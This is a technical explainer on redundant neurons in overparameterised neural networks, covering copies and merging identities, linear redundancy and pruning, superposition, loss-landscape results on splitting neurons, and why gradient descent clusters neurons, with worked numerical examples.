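# Redundant encoding of concepts in overparameterised neural networks: evidence from neuron similarity and clustering

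## What it means for neurons to be redundant

An artificial neural network is a function that passes its input through successive layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and sends that to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In large networks, several neurons in a layer often compute nearly the same thing, or something the rest of the layer already supplies. Researchers call such neurons redundant, but the word can mean that a neuron is nearly a copy of another, that its activations are a weighted sum of other neurons' activations, or that the network works about as well without it. A neuron can have one of these properties and lack another, so measuring one does not establish the others.

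### Neurons, width and concepts

In a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), a neuron has four parts: a vector of incoming weights w, a constant b called the bias, a fixed non-linear function σ, and outgoing weights a. For an input x the neuron computes the weighted sum w·x + b and applies σ to it, and the next layer receives the result multiplied by a. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole network as a sum over its neurons:

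f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Common choices of σ are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. In a convolutional network, which is used mainly for images, the counterpart of a neuron is a filter or channel, a set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image.

Some studies of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use "neuron" more loosely, to include each coordinate of the hidden state (the vector the model carries for each word). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word for coordinates that the architecture itself singles out, for instance by applying σ to each one separately. Where nothing singles them out, one could rotate the coordinates, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have the same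 model with different "neurons". Whether two coordinates look like copies then depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) reports that such networks often have several orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) notes that adding parameters to a deep network that already fits its training data typically improves its performance on new data, whereas classical statistics suggests that such a network should memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. Theiss and colleagues define overparameterisation without mentioning training data. They call a network overparameterised if some rearrangement of its weights preserves its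 function and leads to a narrower network. A network with two exact copies of a neuron in its hidden layer always meets that definition.

A network can have more neurons than it needs without any of them being redundant. Casper and colleagues imagine data in which the first input bit always equals the parity of the remaining N bits (whether they contain an odd or an even number of ones), and the label equals that first bit. One neuron that reads the first bit is enough to predict the label. But a network could also ignore that bit and use 2ᴺ neurons, each of which fires for exactly one pattern of the other bits. For N = 10, that is 1,024 neurons instead of one, and none of them is a weighted sum of the rest.

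A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "stripes" or "negation". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) formalises what it means for a neuron to encode a concept. It treats the neuron as a function from inputs to activations, and the concept as a function from inputs to the probability that the concept is present. The neuron's concept is then the candidate from a list whose function is most similar to the neuron's over a set of test inputs.

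Whether a neuron counts as encoding a concept depends on the similarity measure used. In one simulated case, a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron fires on 5% of all inputs. The neuron fires on 90% of the inputs that contain the concept, and its firing matches the concept's presence or absence on 95% of all inputs. But fewer than 2% of the inputs on which it fires contain the concept.

Neurons that encode the same concept need not be copies of each other, or even similar. Two neurons can each correlate at 0.7 with a concept and have no correlation with each other, because they differ in what else they track.

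### Copies and the merging identity

A copy is a neuron whose incoming weights or activations nearly match another neuron's, up to scale. For example, two ReLU neurons, A and B, have no biases. A has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 0.5, and B has incoming weights (2, 4) and outgoing weight 1. On the input (3, −1), A's weighted sum is 1 and B's is 2, so together they send 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 to the next layer. A single neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 2.5 also sends 2.5. On the input (−3, 1), all the weighted sums are negative, so the pair and the single neuron both send zero.

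The agreement holds for every input. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, state the general rule for any positive number α:

a₁ ReLU(α w·x) + a₂ ReLU(w·x) = (α a₁ + a₂) ReLU(w·x)

In the example, α is 2, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0.5. The rule works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If neurons have biases, the bias must scale with the weights, so it is simplest to treat it as one more incoming weight. If a neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer, the rule applies to each outgoing connection separately.

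With tanh the same merger is only approximate. Let z be A's weighted sum, so B's is 2z. At z = 0.1 the pair contributes 0.2472 and the merged neuron 0.2492, a difference of under 1%, because tanh is nearly linear near zero. At z = 1 the pair contributes 1.34 and the merged neuron 1.90. For large z the pair levels off at 1.5 and the merged neuron at 2.5. Two neurons with equal incoming weights merge exactly for any σ, including tanh.

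Tanh allows a kind of copy that ReLU does not. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a neuron's incoming weights and bias only flips the sign of its output, and negating its outgoing weights cancels that change. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), a study that recovers a network's neurons from wider networks trained to imitate it, counts these sign-flipped neurons as duplicates for activation functions with this symmetry. Negating a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias does not produce a copy, because the new neuron is active only where the original is inactive.

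It is somewhat puzzling that copies exist, since they can be merged. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) asks why a model would have two such neurons when one with twice the outgoing weight would have the same effect.

### Linearly redundant neurons

A neuron is linearly redundant if its activations are nearly a weighted sum of other neurons' activations. Every copy is linearly redundant, since its activations are a multiple of one other neuron's, but a linearly redundant neuron need not be a copy. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each zero or one, three ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have activations x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The third neuron's activation is exactly the sum of the other two, although its correlation with each of them is only about 0.71 over the four possible inputs. It can be removed without changing the network's output by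 adding its outgoing weight to the outgoing weights of both remaining neurons.

The same example shows how much linear redundancy depends on the data. On the input (1, −1), the three activations are 1, 0 and 0, and the sum no longer holds. Merging two ReLU neurons with parallel weights is safe on any input, but removing a neuron in this example is safe only on inputs like those already checked.

Casper and colleagues define the number of non-redundant neurons in a layer as the size of the largest set whose activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This number is the rank of the matrix that lists every neuron's activation on every example. Since few neurons in a trained network have activations that are exact weighted sums of others, they relax the definition with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations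 vary most. They count the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, and subtracting that count from the total number of neurons in the layer gives the number that are redundant.

To build the narrower network, they keep a subset of the neurons and recompute their outgoing weights. If A holds the activations of all the neurons, W their outgoing weights, and A′ the activations of the neurons kept, the new weights W′ are chosen to make A′W′ as close as possible to AW.

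The count shows how many neurons are redundant but not which ones. In the three-neuron example, any one of the three can be removed, because each is a sum or difference of the other two. Rotating the coordinates does not change the rank, however, so the rank remains meaningful for a transformer's hidden state, where searching for copies is less well justified.

### Prunable neurons

A neuron is prunable if deleting it, with nothing else changed, has little effect on the output. Casper and colleagues measure this effect by the share of test examples whose predicted label stays the same. This is stricter than checking whether accuracy is unchanged, because a network could make different mistakes after the deletion and still be equally accurate.

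A neuron may be prunable because it rarely fires, its outgoing weights are small, or later layers discard its output. Whether it can be pruned also depends on which other neurons are removed. Suppose that the correct label leads its nearest rival by 1.5 points and that two duplicate neurons each contribute one point of that lead. Either neuron can be pruned alone, because the correct label still leads by 0.5 points, but pruning both puts the rival ahead and changes the prediction.

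Three constructions by Casper and colleagues show that linear redundancy and prunability are separate properties. Each starts with a narrow network whose output is θ·u, where u is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and θ is the vector of outgoing weights. It then doubles the width of that layer without changing the network's output, and treats the earlier layers the same way.

| Activations of the doubled layer | Outgoing weights | Extra linearly redundant neurons | Extra prunable neurons |
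|---|---|---|---|
| [u, u] | [θ, 0] | yes | yes |
| [u, v], with v orthogonal to u | [θ, 0] | no | yes |
| [u, u] | ½[θ + b, θ − b] | yes | no, if b is large |

With [u, u] and [θ, 0], the layer contains two copies of every neuron, and the network doesn't use the duplicates. With [u, v] instead, the added neurons compute something new, unrelated to u and to each other, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Deleting them wouldn't change the network's output, even though they duplicate nothing.

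A single neuron with activation 2 and outgoing weight θ = 1 gives an output of 2. If it is duplicated with outgoing weights ½[θ + b, θ − b] and b = 9, the copies have weights 5 and −4, and together they still contribute 10 − 8 = 2. Deleting the copy with weight −4 changes the output to 10, and deleting the other changes it to −8. The network as it stands therefore needs both neurons, even though they compute the same thing. Merging them preserves the output, because their weights sum to 5 − 4 = 1, the original weight.

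Whether a network survives the deletion of neurons is therefore not evidence of whether those neurons have copies. In the networks that Casper and colleagues trained, duplication among neurons and tolerance of deletion did not always increase together, so the distinction is not confined to constructed cases.

### Measuring similarity and finding groups

To look for copies in a trained network one needs a number for how alike two neurons are. For weights the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors:

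cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have cosine similarity 1, which is consistent with ReLU neurons with these weights merging exactly. Their Euclidean (straight-line) distance is about 2.24. This separation is appropriate for tanh neurons, where scale matters.

The usual measure of similarity between two neurons' activations is Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity of their activations over the same inputs after subtracting each neuron's mean. It again lies between −1 and 1. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) computes this correlation for every pair of neurons in a language model, with one activation per word of text, and treats a high absolute value as a sign of redundancy. Strong negative correlations count too because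 the next layer can reverse a sign through its weights.

Weight similarity and activation similarity can differ greatly, because weights determine how a neuron would respond to any input, while activations record only its responses to the inputs it receives. Neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine similarity 0, but their activations are identical if the two inputs are always equal. Neurons with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have cosine similarity 0.98, but their weighted sums correlate at −0.98 if the inputs are uncorrelated and the second has a standard deviation 100 times that of the first.

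The next step is to group neurons by similarity, and k-means clustering is one of two standard methods for doing this. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and places k centres among the neurons' vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start. The algorithm also produces k clusters even if the neurons form no natural groups, so the clusters alone do not prove that neurons are copies of one another.

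Hierarchical clustering starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen distance gives the groups, so this threshold determines how many there are. If the distance between clusters is measured between their nearest members, a chain of small steps can link neurons that have little in common. Using the farthest members instead makes the threshold a limit on how different any two neurons in a group can be. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* also clusters neurons with a limit of this kind.

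### Redundancy and superposition

Many concepts can also share one neuron, which is the reverse of redundancy in the sense of many neurons encoding one concept. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is roughly a concept, though they allow for features that no person could name.) Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and the presence of one feature then looks faintly like the presence of others.

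*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120° apart. If one feature is present with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If all three features are present equally, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore loses little information when features are rare and seldom occur together.

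A single layer can show both superposition, which may suggest too few neurons, and redundancy, which may suggest too many. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, only about two of which were non-zero at a time. Every feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and every neuron served 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons identified the feature. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was the other feature in every pair they tested.

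A neuron can also encode several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a layer of 16 neurons on a formula with eight pairs of true-or-false variables, which is true when both variables in at least one pair are true. One neuron per pair would have been enough, but six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15) encoded the pair of variables 3 and 11, and neuron 4 responded to four different pairs. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds such solutions because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones. Neurons that respond to several concepts are therefore weak evidence of superposition by themselves, a caution also found in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

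The six neurons in that code are not identical, because some also belong to other codes. Neuron 0 also belongs to the code for variables 9 and 13, neuron 6 belongs to that code and to the one for variables 5 and 12, and neuron 4 belongs to neither. A layer can therefore encode a concept many times in neurons that look quite different when their weight vectors are compared.

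## Why a wide network can hold copies of a neuron without changing its output

Merging copies of a neuron leaves a network's function unchanged, and so does splitting one neuron into several copies. A wide network can therefore compute anything that a narrower one computes, using many different sets of weights. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have worked out all of these sets.

### Networks with no surplus neurons

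Sussmann (1992) studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result for networks in which every neuron has a bias. Such a network is reducible if it meets any of four conditions:

- a neuron's outgoing weight is zero;
- a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, so its activation is constant;
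- two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias;
- two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

A network that meets none of them is irreducible. Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. He also proved that if two irreducible networks agree on every input, reordering the neurons of one and flipping the signs of some neurons' weights and biases turns it into the other. An irreducible network with three hidden neurons and one output has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent sets of weights at that width.

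For example, the network 2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) + 5 tanh(2x) + 0 tanh(7x) has four neurons. The last has no effect. The second is a sign-flipped copy of the first, so the two merge into −tanh(x + 1). That leaves −tanh(x + 1) + 5 tanh(2x), which is irreducible, so no network with a single tanh neuron can compute this function.

For tanh neurons, the theorem also links linear redundancy to copies. Suppose one neuron's activation equals a weighted sum of other neurons' activations, plus a constant, on every possible input and not just on the training examples. A narrower network could then compute the same function, so the neurons involved must include a pair of copies (possibly sign-flipped) or a constant neuron.

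The activation function also affects whether neurons that aren't copies of a given neuron can replace it without changing the network's output. Suppose the activation function c(t) equals t between 0 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. Then c(t) = ½c(2t) + ½c(2t − 1) for every t, so the two neurons on the right can replace the one on the left, although no two of the three are copies.

Later results cover deeper networks. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves uniqueness for tanh networks with several hidden layers, under assumptions that exclude duplicates: biases within a layer must be non-zero and differ in size, and the ratios of certain weights must not be simple fractions. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) deals with deep networks with polynomial activation functions of sufficiently high degree. For almost every such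 polynomial, reordering neurons is the only way to change the weights without changing the function, if no neuron is inactive and no two neurons in a layer have equal incoming weights.

Randomly drawn weights almost never satisfy any of Sussmann's four conditions exactly. Farrugia-Roberts still considers reducible networks important because training does not choose weights at random.

### Splitting a neuron

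*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) uses Sussmann's result to study how an extra neuron affects training. To split a neuron with outgoing weight a, one adds a second neuron with the same incoming weights and bias, then gives the two neurons outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. These weights add up to a, so the network's output stays the same. λ can be any real number. With λ = 2, for instance, the outgoing weights are 2a and −a.

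The loss measures a network's error on the training examples, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, so it stops at a critical point, where every entry of the gradient is zero. A critical point can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, or a saddle point, where some small changes lower it and others raise it.

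Splitting a neuron preserves critical points, as a small example shows. The network has one input, no biases and one neuron, with an exponential activation function to keep the arithmetic simple. The neuron's incoming weight is ln 2 and its outgoing weight is 1, so the network outputs 2ˣ for input x.

| Input x | Output 2ˣ | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 |

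Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient with respect to the outgoing weight is the sum of error times activation:

(−1 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (−0.25 × 4) = 0

For the incoming weight, each term also includes the input, and the outgoing weight multiplies the whole sum:

1 × [(−1 × 0 × 1) + (1 × 1 × 2) + (−0.25 × 2 × 4)] = 0

The network is therefore at a critical point, and its second derivatives confirm that this is a local minimum.

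If we split the neuron equally, each copy has incoming weight ln 2 and outgoing weight ½. The errors and activations don't change, so the gradient for each outgoing weight is still the first sum, which is zero. The gradient for each incoming weight is ½ times the bracket in the second sum, which is also zero. The gradients are also zero for any other λ, because λ only changes the factor in front of the bracket. One critical point of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the wide one.

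Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to fully connected networks of any depth. Under their embedding principle, the loss landscape of a network (the loss as a function of all its weights) contains every critical point of every narrower network of the same depth. Repeatedly splitting neurons maps each critical point of the narrower network into the wider one's landscape, where K extra neurons generally turn it into a K-dimensional flat set. A longer version, *Embedding Principle* (2021), proves that the same embedding works for any training data, loss function and activation function.

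### How a minimum can become a saddle point

Giving two copies of a neuron different incoming weights can reduce the loss even when no small change to the narrow network would. In the example, changing the copies' weights from ln 2 to ln 2.2 and ln 1.8 makes the output ½(2.2ˣ + 1.8ˣ), which is 1, 2 and 4.04 for the three inputs. The first two errors stay the same and the third shrinks from −0.25 to −0.21, so the loss falls. More generally, weights of ln(2 + s) and ln(2 − s) give an output of 4 + s² at x = 2, so even the smallest separation reduces the loss. The wide network is therefore at a saddle point, although the narrow network computing the same function was at a local minimum.

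If the targets are instead 0, 3 and 3.75, the errors are 1, −1 and 0.25, and the single neuron is again at a local minimum. Splitting it into two equal copies also gives a local minimum, because separating the copies raises the output at x = 2, which is already too high. But if λ = 2, the outgoing weights are 2 and −1, and changing the incoming weights to ln(2 + s) and ln(2 + 2s) reduces the error by lowering the output at x = 2 to 4 − 2s². The line of equivalent networks therefore contains both local minima and saddle points.

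For networks with one output, Fukumizu and Amari proved when a split is a local minimum and when it is a saddle point. They start from a local minimum of the narrow network where the loss curves upward in every direction. The result depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the loss changes as the copies separate in different directions. If the eigenvalues have mixed signs, every split is a saddle point. If they are all positive, the splits with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddle points. If they are all negative, the reverse holds.

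In a simulation with three tanh neurons, Fukumizu and Amari started training near such a minimum, updating the weights after each example. The error barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly as the two neurons' incoming weights moved apart.

Local minima seem to be less common in larger networks. In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) showed that a network with several outputs has more ways to escape them, since the copies' outgoing weights can also move in different directions. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by splitting a neuron in a trained two-neuron network. As the width grew from two to three to four, the number of directions in which the loss curves downward rose from 0 to 1 to 2 on a simple curve-fitting task, and from 3 to 5 to 7 on the Iris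 dataset of flower measurements.

Networks can come close to these inherited critical points during ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 400-neuron ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and examined it when the loss had almost stopped falling. After they removed neurons with very small weights, the remaining neurons formed 58 groups, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9 within each group. They merged each group into one neuron and resumed training, and the narrower network soon stalled at the same loss. The two networks gave the same answer on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. However, the groups could have broken up later, since this was a pause during training.

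If the narrow network already has zero loss, separating the copies cannot lower the loss further. Every split is then a global minimum, so the loss does not push the copies apart.

Training often adds a penalty on large weights. Fukumizu and colleagues expect such a penalty to favour surplus neurons with zero weights over copies, because copies add to the total size of the weights. But this depends on the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A tanh neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 has squared weights that sum to 5. Splitting it into two equal copies gives four weights of 1, whose squares sum to 4, so here the usual squared penalty favours the copies.

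### Perfect solutions in wide networks

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) ask what a wide network must look like if it fits its data perfectly. They assume that some network reaches zero loss and that the narrowest such network has weights that are unique up to reordering. Their theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and no biases. It requires data that cover the whole input space and a smooth activation function with no symmetry around zero.

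Under these assumptions, every neuron in a wider zero-loss network belongs to either a duplicate group or a zero group. The neurons in a duplicate group all have the same incoming weights as one neuron in the minimal network, and their outgoing weights add up to that neuron's outgoing weight. The neurons in a zero group share incoming weights that match no neuron in the minimal network, and their outgoing weights add up to zero. A zero group can be a single neuron with outgoing weight zero.

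Copies account for many of these solutions. If the minimal network has three neurons and the wide one has four, the perfect solutions form 60 flat pieces. In 36 of them, two neurons have identical incoming weights, and in the other 24, one neuron is idle because its outgoing weights are zero. These counts don't measure how much space each kind takes up. An idle neuron's incoming weights can take any values, while a pair of copies can vary only in how they divide their outgoing weights. The pieces with an idle neuron therefore have more dimensions when the network has many inputs and few outputs.

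In the minimal network, each ordering of the neurons is an isolated solution, but one extra neuron is enough to connect them all. An idle neuron's incoming weights can change freely until they match those of another neuron. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from the original to the copy, leaving the original idle. The output stays the same throughout, and repeating these steps can produce any ordering.

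Şimşek and colleagues also counted the flat pieces made of inherited critical points with non-zero loss. By their formulas, if the minimal width is 30 and the network has 31 neurons, each distinct critical point of the 29-neuron network produces about 6.6 such pieces for every piece of perfect solutions. With 300 neurons, it produces fewer than one for every 20,000 pieces of perfect solutions. These counts do not give the probability that training reaches either kind of piece, but wider networks also trained more reliably in experiments. When the researchers trained networks to imitate a four-neuron network, those with five neurons reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while those with 45 did so consistently.

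They tested the theorem itself on 50 networks with ten neurons each, again trained to imitate a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a zero group. In the zero groups, 34 neurons had an outgoing weight of zero and 54 belonged to pairs whose members cancelled each other.

### Recovering a known network

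This experiment uses a teacher–student design, in which one network, the teacher, supplies the correct outputs and other networks, the students, learn to reproduce them. Since the researchers know the teacher's weights, they can check whether similar neurons in a student correspond to a single neuron in the narrower teacher. *Expand-and-Cluster* uses the design on a larger scale and extends the theory to common activation functions and to neurons with biases, which adds further kinds of student neuron that are not copies of a teacher neuron.

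| Group in a student | Incoming weights | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | those of a teacher neuron | the teacher neuron's contribution |
| Zero | shared by the group, otherwise arbitrary | nothing |
| Constant | all zero | a fixed amount, which biases or other constant neurons can cancel |
| Linear | equal or exactly opposite within the group | a linear function, which other groups can cancel |

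Linear groups occur with ReLU because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 together output z, the first neuron's weighted input. By the same identity, a student neuron can replace a teacher neuron that has the opposite incoming weights, as long as a linear group corrects the difference. Neurons in a zero group of two or more are copies of each other but don't match any teacher neuron.

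In practice, student networks rarely reach exactly zero loss, so their copies are only approximate and their surplus neurons are hard to classify individually. The method therefore compares several students trained from different random weights. Neurons that match the teacher's should recur in all of them, while surplus neurons should vary between students.

The procedure pools the incoming weight vectors from all the students and applies hierarchical clustering, using Euclidean distance for most activation functions and cosine distance for ReLU. It cuts the tree at the height that gives the most large clusters, where a large cluster is one whose size is at least a set fraction of the number of students. It then discards clusters whose members point in different directions, which removes constant neurons. Each remaining cluster becomes one neuron, usually with the weights from the student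 with the lowest loss, and further training adjusts the result.

The main test used 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. The teachers were hard to imitate because many of their neurons had parallel incoming weights. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers. It found exactly the right number of neurons in 111 of them and at most four extra in the other seven.

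For one teacher with four neurons, none of 20 students with four neurons reached zero loss. Clustering the neurons of wider students, with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, gave a four-neuron network with zero loss every time.

*Expand-and-Cluster* also recovered teachers that had learned to classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Most of the recovered networks were between 1 and 1.28 times the teacher's width. The exception was the network recovered from a 64-neuron ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10, which had 1.92 times as many neurons as the teacher. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, the method recovered a network with four extra neurons in the last hidden layer.

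These results are strong evidence that wide networks learn the neurons of a narrower network when one exists. They are weaker evidence of how many copies each student contains, because a cluster can be large even if every student contributes only one neuron to it. Some of the images were real, but the students learned from the teacher's outputs, so a perfect solution of known width was certain to exist, which is not guaranteed when people label the data.

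### Whether training ends at copies

Şimşek and colleagues proved that neurons that start out different cannot become exact copies in a finite time under gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Such neurons can still become more similar. Two neurons that already have the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradient and so remain identical.

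In practice, neurons can become similar enough during training to count as copies. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of up to five neurons, without biases, on a function of two inputs. Depending on the width, 10% to 30% of runs ended with at least two neurons sharing the same incoming weights. When the researchers added biases, almost no runs ended this way.

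In many runs with biases, two neurons' incoming weights instead moved steadily closer together while their outgoing weights grew without limit in opposite directions, and the loss kept falling very slowly. Martinelli and colleagues found these "channels to infinity" in shallow and deep networks trained from ordinary random weights on several regression tasks. The channels were more common when the target function was rough, and their losses were similar to those of ordinary minima.

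For tanh networks, *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that weights stay bounded as a sequence of networks approaches an irreducible network of the same width. In a channel the limit is something else. The large outgoing weights magnify the small difference between the two neurons, and together the neurons approach

c σ(w·x) + (v·x) σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The first term is an ordinary neuron, and the second is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input.

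A search that compares only incoming weights would mistake every such pair for redundant copies. For example, two tanh neurons with incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights 50 and −50 together contribute 0.42 on the input 1. Merging them as copies gives an outgoing weight of zero and removes this contribution, while deleting the second neuron raises it to about 38. Martinelli and colleagues expect such pairs in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

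## Why gradient descent produces groups of similar neurons

Neurons start training with different random weights, and gradient descent does not split neurons. If a trained network contains copies of a neuron, training must therefore have moved different neurons towards the same weights. Researchers have traced this movement to small initial weights, dropout, weight decay and noise in the gradients.

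### Clustering in the XOR problem

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, proved that neurons cluster in a network simple enough to follow by hand. The network learns XOR ("exclusive or"). It receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give a positive output if they are equal (label 1) and a negative output if they differ (label −1). The four possible inputs are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

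The network has one hidden layer of 2k ReLU neurons without biases. Half have an outgoing weight of 1 and the other half −1, and training changes only the incoming weights:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x) − ReLU(uᵢ·x)]

The loss for an input x is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Until then, each update on x changes every neuron that is active on it. If the learning rate (step size) is η, the update adds ηx to the incoming weights of an active neuron with outgoing weight 1 when the label is 1, and subtracts ηx when the label is −1.

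The four inputs form two opposite pairs, so each neuron is active on one input from each pair. For example, a neuron with outgoing weight 1 and incoming weights (0.0002, −0.0001) is active on (1, 1) and (1, −1). With η = 0.01, the first update adds (0.01, 0.01) to the incoming weights and subtracts (0.01, −0.01), which makes the neuron active on (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1). The second update adds (0.01, 0.01) again and subtracts (−0.01, 0.01).

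| Updates | Incoming weights | Angle to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.0002, −0.0001) | 72° |
| 1 | (0.0002, 0.0199) | 44° |
| 2 | (0.0202, 0.0199) | 0.4° |
| 3 | (0.0202, 0.0399) | 18° |
| 4 | (0.0402, 0.0399) | 0.2° |

The changes from the two inputs with label −1 cancel, while those from (1, 1) accumulate. A neuron that starts active on (−1, −1) moves towards (−1, −1) in the same way. It is inactive on (1, 1) and receives no gradient from that input, so it never switches to moving towards (1, 1).

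Brutzkus and Globerson's lemma states this for all neurons with outgoing weight 1. If such a neuron starts out active on an input x with label 1, its incoming weights always have the form

w = aηx + v

where a counts the updates at which x still had a non-zero loss. The remainder v has a dot product with (−1, 1) of less than 2η in size. The first term grows while the sideways part of v stays bounded, so the neuron turns towards x. The proof needs initial weights that are much smaller than a single update, since larger ones would take longer to outweigh. Neurons with outgoing weight −1 turn towards (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the same way.

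The theorem that follows applies when k is greater than 16. With more than 99% probability, gradient descent fits all four inputs, and every neuron ends up near the direction of one of them. The guaranteed maximum angle depends on the learning rate η and is about 14° when kη is 0.01. With k = 50, the network's 100 neurons therefore form four groups.

Four neurons (k = 2) are enough to compute XOR, with one for each input, but training usually fails at that size. Each of the two neurons with outgoing weight 1 is equally likely to start out active on (1, 1) or on (−1, −1). With probability ½, both start out active on the same input, and no neuron ever learns the other. The same is true of the two neurons with outgoing weight −1 and the remaining two inputs, so all four inputs are covered with probability only ¼, and the network misclassifies at least one input with probability at least 0.75.

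With k = 50, there is a more than 99% probability that between 11 and 39 of the 50 neurons of each sign start out active on any given input. Extra width makes it likely that at least one neuron starts near each direction the task requires. It also produces copies as a by-product, because several neurons start near each direction and all turn towards it.

### Longer inputs and handwritten digits

Training on XOR covers every possible input, so it cannot show how a network handles new ones. Brutzkus and Globerson therefore extended the task to longer inputs of several pairs of numbers. The label is 1 if the numbers in at least one pair are equal. The network applies each filter to every pair and keeps only the filter's largest activation.

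They then built a "decoy" training set, which a network can fit without learning the full rule. It had six examples with label 1, each containing all four possible pairs, and six with label −1, each containing both unequal pairs. To fit these examples, a network needs to detect only one of the two equal pairs and one of the two unequal pairs. If it detects (1, 1) but not (−1, −1), it will misclassify new inputs in which (−1, −1) is the only equal pair.

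Networks with k = 2 and k = 100 both reached zero training error on the decoy set, but only the larger one learned the full rule, with filters clustered around all four pairs. For training sets of this kind, Brutzkus and Globerson proved that networks with k of at least 120 learn the rule with high probability, while those with k = 2 fit the data but learn a wrong rule with probability at least about 0.69. The larger network's advantage depends on the share of examples that contain every pair their label allows. If that share is 98% for each label, the large network needs only two training examples, whereas the small one needs at least 129 to be as reliable. If the share is 70% or less, the theorem guarantees no advantage.

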